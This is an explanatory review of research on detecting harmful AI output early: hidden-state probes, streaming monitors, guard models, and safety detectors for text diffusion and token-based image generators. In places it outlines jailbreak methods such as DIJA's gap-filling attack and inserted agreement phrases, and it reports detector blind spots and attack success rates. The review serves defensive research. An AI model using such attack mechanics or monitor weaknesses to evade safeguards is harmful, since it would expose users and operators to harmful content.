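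A probe's accuracy also depends on which part of the model it reads. Most probes read the hidden state, which is the running total of everything the layers have added. He et al. got better results by reading the separate contributions of the attention layers or of the small networks that follow them. On chemical weapons, reading the small networks' output instead of the hidden state raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points, a larger gain than the new training method gave in the paper's breakdown.

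Probes can still flag harmless text that contains many technical terms. Most of the probes, including the new one, flagged conversations about how to spread a virus in the game *Plague Inc.* He et al. also found that performance declines in long professional discussions, where technical language can keep the score high for many tokens in a row.

### Which developers use probes in production?

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks, according to Kramár and colleagues. They don't describe the deployed system in detail, but in their experiments the probe classified clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

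Anthropic's publications are less consistent about how fully its probe system has been deployed. The paper states that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 but calls the December test a shadow deployment, while the company's post calls the same test a deployment.

OpenAI also uses a two-stage design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive topics such as biology, and a check that takes more compute and runs only on those conversations. The description they quote refers to the first stage as a topical classifier model and doesn't mention hidden states, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses probes.

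## How early does token-by-token writing give a warning?

A probe can recognize many harmful requests before a language model writes its first word, and it can recognize harmful text soon after the model begins to write it. There is weaker evidence that a probe can predict harmful text while the answer is still harmless. In the most direct test, from Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a model continued 500 harmless openings. Overall, 12% of the continuations turned unsafe, but the rate was 43% for the openings that the probe scored highest.

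### Three kinds of warning

Suppose a user asks for a story about a burglar. The model writes 300 harmless words, and then the burglar explains how to disable a particular alarm in enough detail for a reader to do it. Before the answer begins, a detector could recognize that the request is likely to lead to harmful text. During the 300 harmless words, it could predict that harmful text will follow. From the 301st word, it could recognize the harmful text.

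A test of prediction has to use the detector's score at a point where the answer is still harmless, then check what the model writes next. Many tests of "early" detection don't do this. If every request in a test is harmful, a detector can appear to predict very well by raising an alarm at the first token of every answer. A test that scores finished answers only measures whether the detector recognizes harmful text the model has already written.

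### A baseline that reads only text

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a streaming content monitor that reads the request and the answer as text and scores each new token for harm as the model writes it. The monitor is a separate model, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and it uses none of the writing model's hidden states. It is therefore a useful baseline for internal probes, which have to use less compute, warn earlier or be more accurate to justify needing access to those states.

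Its training data, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 requests with answers, and 12,837 of the answers are harmful. A language model labeled each sentence, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. Li and colleagues chose this rule of thumb after two other methods gave poor labels. Ant Group's researchers inspected the word labels by hand and found substantial noise.

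The monitor learns from the word labels and from one label for the whole answer. A third term in the loss connects the two:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_answer + c_answer·c_max)

Here c_answer is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and c_max is the highest probability for any single token. If c_answer is 0.9 but c_max is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising c_max to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. The term therefore trains the monitor to rate at least one token as harmful in any answer that it rates as harmful.

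The monitor stops the answer once k tokens score above a threshold. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The table compares the monitor with an ordinary classifier built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Detector | When it judges | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | After the whole answer | 98.3% | 1.9% |
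| Ordinary classifier | After every token | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Streaming content monitor | After every token | 98.0% | 2.1% |

An ordinary classifier learns from complete answers and raises many false alarms on incomplete ones. The monitor avoids these false alarms and is nearly as accurate as a check on the finished text.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words. Roughly a third of the words in these answers are labeled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly, so a reader would have seen about 25 words labeled harmful by the time the monitor stopped the answer.

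The monitor does more than recognize harmful requests. Of the harmless answers in FineHarm, 37% respond to harmful requests, so a detector that flagged every answer to a harmful request would have a false-positive rate of about 37%, while the monitor's is 2.1%. But it may also rely partly on writing style. Before filtering, about 41% of the harmful answers came from one uncensored version of Llama, while all the harmless ones came from an existing dataset. A monitor that recognized the uncensored model's style could stop its answers early without detecting anything harmful in them.

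### Probes that read along

Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, use the writing model's own hidden states for the same task. Their probe reads a single middle layer, takes less than a millisecond per token and reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions. They describe it as a low-compute substitute that favors speed over accuracy. Agreement with the guard also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a probe that matched it perfectly would repeat its mistakes.

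*Safety Beyond the Interface* also proposes stopping answers partway through, but its experiments test how well a probe recognizes harmful content in complete requests and answers, using the hidden state at the last token. The probe's F1 score was 0.99 on requests from WildJailbreak, higher than on the other two benchmarks, but this test left out the dataset's adversarial prompts. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

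SingProbe, the system in Ant Group's report, is a small attention network that reads three layers of the writing model. At each token, it scores the request, the safety of the answer so far and the risk that the answer contains false information. In the main test, the request scores don't give a warning before the model starts its answer, because the program averages them over the answer's tokens, up to 512.

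Ant Group built a benchmark called SingStreamBench to test how well SingProbe finds the start of harmful text. Some of its answers refuse a harmful request, and others continue a harmless opening without becoming harmful. A detector that reacts to the request or the topic will raise false alarms on these. In other answers, a disclaimer or background information comes before the harmful part. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, read each answer one sentence at a time and marked the first sentence that made the text so far unsafe. People then checked 210 examples. A larger version of the benchmark has 2,428.

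The table gives AUROCs for SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash, an Ant Group model, and for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate Alibaba model that also scores every token. The "whole answers" columns use the highest token score in each answer, and the "tokens" columns compare each token's score with its label.

| Test set | SingProbe, whole answers | Qwen3Guard, whole answers | SingProbe, tokens | Qwen3Guard, tokens |
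|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingStreamBench | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.960 | 0.890 |
| SingStreamBench, larger version | 0.978 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.853 |
| FineHarm | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.954 |

The two detectors perform about equally well on FineHarm, but SingProbe has a clear lead on answers designed to separate harmful text from harmful requests. Part of that lead may come from the labels, because Kimi-K2.6 also helped label SingProbe's training data. The lead doesn't depend much on SingProbe's training method, because another probe trained on the same data with the softmax-weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++* had the same average token AUROC, 0.948.

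These tests used answers that other models had already written. When Ling-3.0-flash wrote its own answers, SingProbe's average F1 was 0.65, the highest of four detectors. With the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, it was 0.47, the lowest. This test treated the majority vote of the other three detectors as the correct label, so the scores measure agreement more than accuracy.

SingProbe wrongly flagged about 0.01% of answers to ordinary requests across five datasets, which mostly cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These are easy cases because hardly any of them touch on dangerous subjects. Running the probe during generation increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45%.

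A detector with a high token-level AUROC may still miss the first harmful word, because how soon it stops an answer also depends on the threshold and on any smoothing. For example, an exponential moving average might give each new score a weight of 0.3. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the first harmful token and stays there, the average doesn't pass a threshold of 0.8 until the fifth, so smoothing delays the warning by four tokens.

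### Testing a warning phrase

Language models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, built a detector called SafeProbing on this tendency. During generation, a program temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures how probable the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical":

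L = −(average log-probability of the tokens in "illegal and unethical")

A low L means that the warning is a likely continuation of the text, according to the model. The program stops the answer if L falls below 2.0, meaning a typical probability of at least 0.14 per token. The cut-off depends on the warning phrase. In answers to one type of jailbreak, L averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 2.28 for "against the law".

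SafeProbing uses output probabilities from a fine-tuned copy of the model, while the original model writes the answer. Despite its name, it doesn't use a probe in the sense of a classifier on hidden states. The copy has to process the text as well, so the method probably takes more compute than a hidden-state probe. Fine-tuning helped only a little. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original model's own probabilities gave an average defense success rate of 90.3% across three types of attack, compared with 93.1% for the fine-tuned copy.

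By default, the program checks a random 20% of the tokens. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts on Qwen2.5-7B that ended without a harmful answer.

| When the program checks | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 26.7% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| After the whole answer | 28.8% | 33.1% | 61.5% |
| At 5% of tokens | 93.1% | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| At 20% of tokens | 96.0% | 87.9% | 95.6% |

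Checking only at the end did much worse than checking during generation. The gap was smaller on Mistral-7B, where success rates were 75.6% to 91.0% at the end and 96.2% to 99.0% during generation. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal was strongest immediately after harmful text and faded as the answer continued. SafeProbing therefore recognizes harm as the model writes it, but these results don't show that it can predict harm before the model writes it.

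As with SafeRedir's any-step scores, the comparison favors frequent checks and doesn't include false-alarm rates. In a 300-token answer, checking 5% of the tokens gives 15 chances to raise an alarm, while checking at the end gives one. A fairer test would set each schedule's threshold so that all schedules had the same false-alarm rate. Other evidence suggests that timing does matter. On the original Qwen model, the lowest L during an answer separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly than the L at the end.

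### Predicting the answer from the request

The model computes the hidden states at the end of a request before it writes any of the answer, so they offer the earliest possible internal warning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) train probes on the hidden states of the request's tokens to predict what the model will do. In their safety example, the probe predicts whether the model will fail to refuse a malicious request. This is more useful than recognizing malicious requests in general, because the model would refuse many of them anyway.

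Conformal prediction uses validation data to set a threshold for when the probe's predictions count as confident. If the probe confidently predicts that the model will fail to refuse, the program overrides the model and refuses. Otherwise, the model can answer as usual.

Jailbreaks make this kind of warning less reliable. *Before the Last Token* tested probes on three language models. The probes read only the last token of each request and were trained on plainly worded harmful requests and harmless ones. They caught most new harmful requests that were plainly worded but missed many jailbreaks, and they sometimes flagged harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In the missed jailbreaks, the hidden states of earlier tokens contained evidence of harm, so a probe that reads the whole request might catch some of them.

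A detector can also wait for the answer to begin. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *TrajGuard* that hidden states during the answer give a stronger and more stable sign of a jailbreak than those of the prompt. As the model writes, these states gradually move closer to a region associated with high risk.

*Blink of an eye* showed that the first few words of an answer can greatly change the chance that it will be harmful, so even a perfect reading of the request would leave some uncertainty.

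### Predicting harm from a harmless opening

*AERIC* (2026) trains a probe specifically to predict harmful text that the model has not yet written. If the harmful part of an answer begins at token o, the label for token t is

1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

The probe therefore learns to recognize the first harmful token and the H tokens before it. The position of the first harmful token comes from FineHarm.

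AERIC combines this hazard score f_t with two others:

g_t = f_t − α·c_t + β·r_t

The support score c_t is high for safe or calming text, which reduces false alarms on emotional but appropriate answers. The drift score r_t measures how far the hidden state has moved from that of the request. Training on safe and unsafe answers to the same request pushes the unsafe ones toward a higher drift score. All three scores are linear and use 128 numbers computed from one layer, so the probe has only 387 trained parameters. An exponential moving average then smooths the combined score.

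Although AERIC is trained to predict, neither of its main tests measures prediction alone. The first uses the smoothed score at the end of a complete reply, so it measures how well AERIC recognizes harmful text that has already been written. On DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which harm often depends on context, AERIC's AUROC with Qwen3-8B was 0.714, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. On a set of harmful advice, the AUROCs were 0.858 and 0.822, respectively.

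The separate contributions of the scores fit this reading. On the advice set, the hazard score alone had an AUROC of 0.687, and adding the support score raised it to 0.843. *AERIC* attributes the gain to advice that is assertive but acceptable. The labels may be another reason. The hazard label returns to 0 once the harmful part has begun, so the hazard score was never meant to identify a harmful reply at its end.

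The second test measures how soon AERIC raises an alarm while a model answers harmful requests. The alarm threshold was set to flag at most 10% of safe answers in a separate set of examples.

| Requests | Model | Alarm within 8 tokens | Alarm within 64 tokens | Tokens withheld per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% | 32.5 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-4-E4B | 34.4% | 46.6% | 23.5 |
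| SocialHarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 32.8 |
| SocialHarmBench | Gemma-4-E4B | 67.6% | 73.6% | 41.9 |

Most of the alarms came within the first eight tokens, when an answer has barely begun, so AERIC was probably responding mainly to the request. All the requests in this test are harmful, and the test counts every alarm as a success, even if the model was about to refuse. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 10.6% of HarmBench requests with Qwen3-8B. This low rate may be partly correct, because a guard that judges answers should not raise an alarm during a refusal.

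The result for speed is clearer. AERIC increased the time needed to generate an answer by 2.3%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B increased it by 79%.

Ant Group's test of harmless openings comes closer to measuring prediction. Of its 500 openings, 350 came from answers that later turned unsafe and 150 from answers that stayed safe. For each opening, the researchers recorded SingProbe's score at the last token. Ling-3.0-flash then generated eight continuations, and a separate guard model classified each one as safe or unsafe.

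The share of unsafe continuations rose steadily with the score, from about 2% in the lowest group to 43% in the highest. SingProbe must have done more than distinguish the two sources of the openings, because even if all the unsafe continuations had come from the 350 openings, only about 17% of their continuations would have been unsafe. But the openings belong to different requests, and some requests are more likely than others to produce harm. As with image generators, a detector could predict well here from the request alone.

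Even in the highest-scoring group, 57% of the continuations were safe. An operator who stopped every answer in that group would block more safe answers than unsafe ones. The score would be more useful for deciding which answers to monitor more closely.

A second experiment largely controls for the request. Ant Group chose 16 openings that had each led to three to five unsafe continuations out of eight. The model extended each opening by 64 tokens in 24 different ways, and SingProbe scored the end of each extension. The model then completed every extension eight times, producing 3,072 answers. Discarding the higher-scoring half of the extensions reduced the share of unsafe answers from about 76% to 53%. Choosing extensions by how many of their completions were actually unsafe gave the same result.

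The extensions may already have contained harmful text, which could explain why the prediction looks nearly perfect. Judging from the figures, about 99% of the completions from the discarded extensions were unsafe, as one would expect if most of those extensions had already turned harmful, since no later text could make the answer safe again. It is also unclear why 76% of all completions were unsafe when the chosen openings had produced unsafe continuations only 38% to 63% of the time. A stricter test would use only extensions that were still harmless after 64 tokens.

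### Warnings during a reasoning trace

Some models write a long reasoning trace before their answer. If the service hides the trace, a detector can use all of it before the user sees anything.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows that a model's hidden states during its reasoning can reveal its final answer to a multiple-choice question. Probes were trained on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and tested on 528 general-knowledge questions and 157 difficult science questions. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. Attention probes, which combine the hidden states of many tokens, could predict the answer from the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's.

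These probes predict which option the model will choose, not whether an answer will be safe. Safety may be easier to predict in one respect, because the request already provides a lot of information about it. But a model may discuss dangerous details in its trace and then refuse to give them. A probe that recognizes harmful text would raise a false alarm in that case, so predicting the safety of the answer requires different labels from judging the trace.

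### Half an answer and half an image

Harm at the end of an answer is the hardest to detect early, however obvious it will be once the model writes it, because a half-written answer is exact but incomplete. A half-denoised image is complete but blurred, so small details are the hardest to detect.

More steps make the whole image clearer, so the evidence for most kinds of harm can build up gradually. In text, additional tokens help only if they contain or point to something harmful. In the burglar story, 200 more harmless words might give a detector almost no evidence, and then a single sentence could be enough to show that the text is harmful.

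Timing also matters more for text than for images. An image service can discard a picture even at the last step, before the user sees it, but a chat service that displays each token immediately will show part of a harmful passage unless the detector raises an alarm before the passage starts. Deleting the passage afterwards doesn't help if the user has already read or copied it.

An operator can reduce this problem by displaying the text with a short delay. If the detector raises an alarm d tokens after harmful text begins, and the program always holds back the latest B tokens, the reader sees

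max(0, d − B)

harmful tokens. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second. Holding back 25 tokens makes the user wait half a second longer for the first word, after which the text appears at its normal speed. A detector that needs 20 tokens to recognize a harmful passage would then stop the answer before any of the passage appeared. With no delay, the detector would have to predict the passage before the model wrote it.

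## What do text diffusion models and token-based image generators show?

Most image generators refine a whole picture by denoising, while most language models write from left to right. These two groups differ in both medium and order, so comparing them can't show which difference affects how early a warning is possible. Two less common designs help separate the effects of medium and order. Text diffusion models write by denoising, and token-based image generators produce a picture piece by piece. The table shows what each design has produced halfway through a run.

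| | By denoising | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The whole picture, blurred | Often the top half, sharp |
| Text | Words scattered across the answer, with gaps | The first half, complete |

Studies of text diffusion models suggest that harmful text becomes easier to recognize as the model fills in its answer, and that the first few steps often determine whether it refuses. There seem to be no published detectors that check for harmful content inside token-based image generators while they generate.

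### How a model writes text by denoising

LLaDA and Dream are open text diffusion models, most versions of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. To answer a request, a program takes these steps:

1. It adds a fixed number of masked positions, such as 128, after the prompt.
2. The network reads the prompt and every position at once, and gives each masked position a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
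3. The program fills some of the masked positions, usually those where the network is most confident, and leaves the rest masked.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

A word near the end of the answer can therefore appear before the first word. A token normally stays the same once the program has filled it in, but the hidden state at its position still changes because the network processes the whole text again at every step.

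Choosing the most probable token at every masked position gives a complete draft as early as step 1, much like the clean estimate of an image. But the network predicts the token at each position separately, so an early draft may not make sense. If half the likely answers begin "I cannot" and the other half begin "Sure, here", the draft might begin "I here".

Text diffusion programs often divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next, which makes generation partly left-to-right. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) used four blocks of 32 tokens and 128 steps. After 32 steps, the first quarter of the answer is complete and the rest is empty.

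### D²-Monitor: extra checks for uncertain cases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, a team from Oxford and Shenzhen, built a two-stage detector for LLaDA models. At each denoising step s, it averages the hidden states over all tokens. A linear probe turns this average into a score d_s, which is positive for unsafe and negative for safe. A score close to zero means that the probe is uncertain, and the paper calls such a step a hesitation. The detector counts these steps:

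n = number of steps with |d_s| < τ

If n is at most λ, each step counts as one vote for safe or unsafe, and the majority decides. Otherwise, a larger probe makes the decision using the hidden states from the first hesitation to the last.

Suppose a run of eight steps gives the scores −2.0, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4. With τ = 0.6, steps 2 to 5 are hesitations, so n is 4. If λ is 2, the larger probe reads those four steps. If λ is 5, the vote is five to three for unsafe.

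Scores near zero often change sign at the next step, while scores far from zero rarely do. Hesitations also tend to come in a row. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the linear probe's F1 was about 0.90 for runs without hesitations but between 0.55 and 0.77 for the runs with the most. This is partly expected, since a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary. Liu and colleagues found that n predicted these mistakes better than the uncertainty in the model's token predictions did. They didn't compare n with the simplest alternative, the probe's score on the average of all the steps.

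The larger probe is trained only on runs with at least one hesitation. In tests with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, it handled about a quarter of the prompts from WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless requests. Across the four models tested, 64% to 88% of the prompts it received were adversarial, compared with 47% of the whole set.

The table gives macro-F1 on WildGuardMix for 32-step runs. The fourth column gives the score of the better of two larger probes that read every step of every run.

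| Model | Linear probe, last step | Linear probe, average of all steps | Larger probe on every run | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.872 | 0.891 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.895 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.894 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.835 |

Much of the gain comes from training the larger probe on difficult cases. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, this training raised the probe's F1 from 0.878 to 0.893 even when it judged every run. Sending it only the uncertain runs raised the score further, to 0.895, and reduced the average computation.

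These results give little evidence of how early a warning is possible. The labels apply to the prompts, which the network can read in full from the first step. D²-Monitor also can't count the hesitations and votes until the last step. The baselines include a probe on the last step but none on the first, when the answer is still empty and any signal must come from the request.

A text filter can do the same job before generation begins. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model that reads only the prompt, reached an F1 of 0.899 after fine-tuning on the same data. On a new dataset, ToxicChat, it scored 0.804, while D²-Monitor scored at most 0.753. D²-Monitor has the advantage of being much smaller, using fewer than a million parameters on average, compared with 1.1 billion for the guard model.

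### Harmful text inside the first block

Lee and colleagues measured how harmful each position in LLaDA's answers looked as the first block filled in, using the cosine similarity between the position's hidden state and a "harmful direction". On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, this signal was weak at first, stronger in the middle and strongest near the end of the block. In image diffusion, SafeRedir's latent-only classifier started near chance and similarly improved as the picture formed.

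They also tracked "risky" tokens, which scored above a benign threshold when the program filled them in. The table shows what share of them were still risky later in the run.

| Outcome of the jailbreak | After 32 more steps | After 96 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 80% | 72% |
| Failed | 64% | 60% |

Most of these tokens stay risky, as expected, because the program doesn't replace them. The rest stop being risky because the text around them changes. How long a token stays risky is also weak evidence about the outcome. By Bayes' rule, a token that is still risky after 32 steps multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by 0.80/0.64, or 1.25. The number of risky tokens might better distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

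The defense built on these measurements checks the answer once, after the first block. A logistic regression with about 4,000 parameters classifies the average hidden state of the 32 finished tokens. If it flags them, the program masks the whole block again, along with 80% of the prompt, and regenerates the text while steering it toward a refusal.

The strength of the steering depends on the current hidden state:

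g = (h·v − τ)/δ, limited to between 0 and 1

Here v is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For LLaDA, τ is 7. If δ were 2, a projection h·v of 8 would give half strength, and a projection above 9 would give full strength. The researchers computed v while every answer position was still masked, so v can only reflect the request.

Lee and colleagues report that the regression had an AUROC of 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream, but they describe the test examples only as harmful and benign generation states. If all the harmful examples came from harmful requests, the regression could do very well just by recognizing the request.

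The correction works less well than these figures might suggest. One attack, DIJA, gives the model a harmful text with gaps that only harmful words fit. On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded on 85.5% of JailbreakBench requests without the defense and 63.4% with it. With the defense on but the prompt left unmasked, the rate was 82%, so masking the prompt seems to account for most of the benefit. Instead of relying on the correction, an operator could refuse whenever the detector raises an alarm.

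Checking early made the correction more effective. In a test on Dream, the DIJA attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came after a quarter of the run and 76% when it came at the end. This result concerns how easily the program can still change the answer and doesn't show that the detector is more accurate early on.

A single early check can also miss harm in later blocks. On LLaDA, checking after every block reduced the attack success rate from 59.3% to 52.6% and barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Lee and colleagues considered this gain too small to justify increasing the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4% above an unprotected run.

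### Separating the step from the position

A model that writes from left to right produces the first words of its answer first, so an experiment on it can't show whether those words matter because they were written first or because they come first in the text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used text diffusion models to separate these effects in *Beyond Token Positions*.

On harmful requests, they found that the words "sorry" and "can't" were most often the leading candidates within the first 8% of denoising steps, at positions in the first 2% to 8% of the answer. They then inserted either a refusal or an agreement to help ("Sure, here are the following steps:") at different positions in the empty answer before step 1, and let the model fill in the rest. The table shows the share of requests from StrongREJECT, another harmful set, that ended in an unsafe answer. Base models have had no safety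 training.

| Model | Inserted phrase | No phrase | Phrase at the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream-Instruct | Agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream-Base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |

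A phrase present from the first step can change the outcome even when it is near the end of the answer, but its position still matters a great deal. On Dream, a phrase three quarters of the way through the answer had little effect.

Two sample answers show how models generate text to fit around the phrase. In one, a base model filled the space before the inserted refusal with a question about recruiting people for a militarist movement, which made the refusal read as a reply. In the other, a safety-trained model opened with a refusal, reached the inserted agreement and then gave instructions for an attack. A detector that treated an opening refusal as a sign of safety would wrongly classify this second answer as safe.

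The phrase was always in place before step 1, so this experiment varied only its position. To vary the step, Wang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and fixed a single "sorry" or "can't" in the answer at a chosen step. Fixing the word early made unsafe answers less common, but the benefit faded after step 8 in the base models and was largely gone by steps 16 to 32 in the others. They fixed a word only when it was already the leading candidate somewhere in the answer. If that happened less often at later steps, that alone would have made the effect fade.

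While generating an unsafe answer, a text diffusion model usually shows signs of a refusal that never appears in the final text. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a word associated with refusing was the leading candidate at some point for at least one of the first 16 positions. LLaDA filled in such a word in only 4.1% of these answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. Refusal words stayed in the lead for an average of 7.4 steps in a row in unsafe answers and 21.3 in safe ones. Dream gave similar results, although its list of refusal words includes "really" and "information", which also appear in ordinary text.

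A detector might use how long the signal lasts, since a brief signal suggests that the model recognized a harmful request but is about to answer it. However, Wang and colleagues compared safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests, so their results don't show how often harmless requests would cause the same pattern. Their program uses the signal to change the answer, filling in a refusal word if such words stay probable enough for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, this reduced unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10% to 5.3% on Dream.

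Success rates for attacks on these models vary widely between studies. Under the DIJA attack, LLaDA-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 8.6% of StrongREJECT requests in tests by Wang and colleagues and to 89% in tests by Lee and colleagues. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. On Dream, Lee and colleagues measured 80% with one judge and 5% with the other. But both judges gave a rate of about 89% on LLaDA, so the two studies probably set up the attack differently.

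### Guidance in the first quarter of a run

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, also intervene early, but without a trained detector. Their method, SAD, compares the unfinished answer with up to 1,000 unsafe reference texts. It averages the references, giving more weight to those that match the answer so far, and uses the result to adjust the probability p of each token:

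p_new ∝ p·(p/p_unsafe)^β

Suppose two tokens both have a p of 0.2, but the first has a p_unsafe of 0.4 and the second has a p_unsafe of 0.1. With β = 1, the second becomes four times as likely as the first.

The strength β depends on how well the answer matches the references, but it can't serve as a harm score at the start of generation. Every answer position is masked then, so every reference matches equally well, and the comparison leaves out the prompt. By the paper's formula, β therefore starts near its maximum for every request, harmful or not. If an answer matched none of the references, the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, and positions filled at a steady rate, β would fall to about 23% of its starting value once a tenth of the positions were filled and to about 3% once a quarter were filled.

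In its main safety tests, SAD was active for only about the first quarter of the steps. It helped most against PAD, an attack that steers several parts of the answer at once, cutting the attack's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 from 43.6% to 29%. DIJA's success rate fell only from 64.3% to 62.8%.

On plain harmful requests, SAD reduced LLaDA-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6% with a disturbance in only the first 28% of the steps, which supports the finding that refusals depend on the early steps. The share of harmful answers barely changed (4.6% before, 4.2% after), so most answers with SAD were neither refusals nor harmful, at least according to the automatic judges.

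When Yusuf and colleagues used SAD to stop a model from repeating its training data, later steps mattered more. Guiding the model through the first three quarters of the run worked better than stopping the guidance halfway. The references in this test were the training texts themselves, so an answer that copied one would keep matching it, and β would stay high.

### Does order or medium matter more?

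Neither the type of output nor the generation method seems to matter much for detecting harm from the request. Probes detect harmful requests in left-to-right text models, and detectors find them in the first steps of image diffusion. In all these designs, the network processes the whole prompt before it produces any output.

The order in which tokens are generated probably matters for warnings that come from the output, but generating in blocks makes the evidence from text diffusion hard to interpret. If the last 20 tokens of a 128-token answer are harmful, and the model fills four blocks of 32 in sequence at one token per step, none of those 20 can appear before step 97. A detector then faces the same problem as in left-to-right text. If the whole answer were instead one block filled in random order, about five of the 20 would appear in the first 32 steps.

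A researcher could run LLaDA on the same requests with both settings and compare how soon a probe recognizes harmful answers. The model and the medium would be identical, so any difference would come from the generation order. Choosing answers in which the harmful content appears near the end would make the test more sensitive.

### Image generators that write tokens

A token-based image generator uses an encoder to turn pictures into grids of tokens, each representing a small patch. A network learns to generate these tokens much as a language model generates words, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. Some generators fill the grid row by row from the top. Others produce a series of complete grids, each finer than the last, and still others fill in masked tokens, as LLaDA does. Some models handle both text and images in a single network.

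Research on row-by-row and coarse-to-fine image generators could test the effect of generation order within a single medium. Suppose a picture has a 16-by-16 grid of tokens and a weapon appears only in the bottom four rows. A row-by-row generator writes at least 192 of its 256 tokens, or 75%, before it reaches the weapon. A coarse-to-fine generator with grids 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens wide writes 341 tokens in total. It finishes a rough 8-by-8 version of the whole picture after 85 of them, or 25%. If order determines when harm becomes readable, the harm should be readable earlier in the coarse-to-fine generator.

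The within-prompt test proposed for image diffusion would suit this comparison, because without it a probe could do well at the first token using only information about the request.

Restarting a run from several points along it would show when the content becomes settled. The theorem in *Blink of an eye* should apply to images generated row by row as it does to text. For the weapon in the bottom rows, the chance that it reappears after a restart might jump at a single token, as happens in some texts, or rise gradually as the scene above makes a weapon more likely.

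## How reliable is detection on new data and against adversarial prompts?

Detectors usually do worse on data unlike their training examples, especially when those examples lacked variety. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset can miss nearly every harmful request from a new source, while probes trained on many datasets still score most new harmful requests above harmless ones. That may not be enough in practice, because harmful requests are rare and false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. Results vary widely when attackers target the detector itself. One safeguard had a single serious failure in 198,000 attempts, while one probe caught none of 300 attacks.

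### How many alarms are correct?

If a share p of requests is harmful, and a detector has a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F, the share of its alarms that are correct is

precision = p·T/(p·T + (1 − p)·F)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. IGD's false-positive rate averaged 16.78% at a true-positive rate of 95%. At those rates, only about 5% of IGD's alarms would be correct even if one request in 100 were harmful.

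The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

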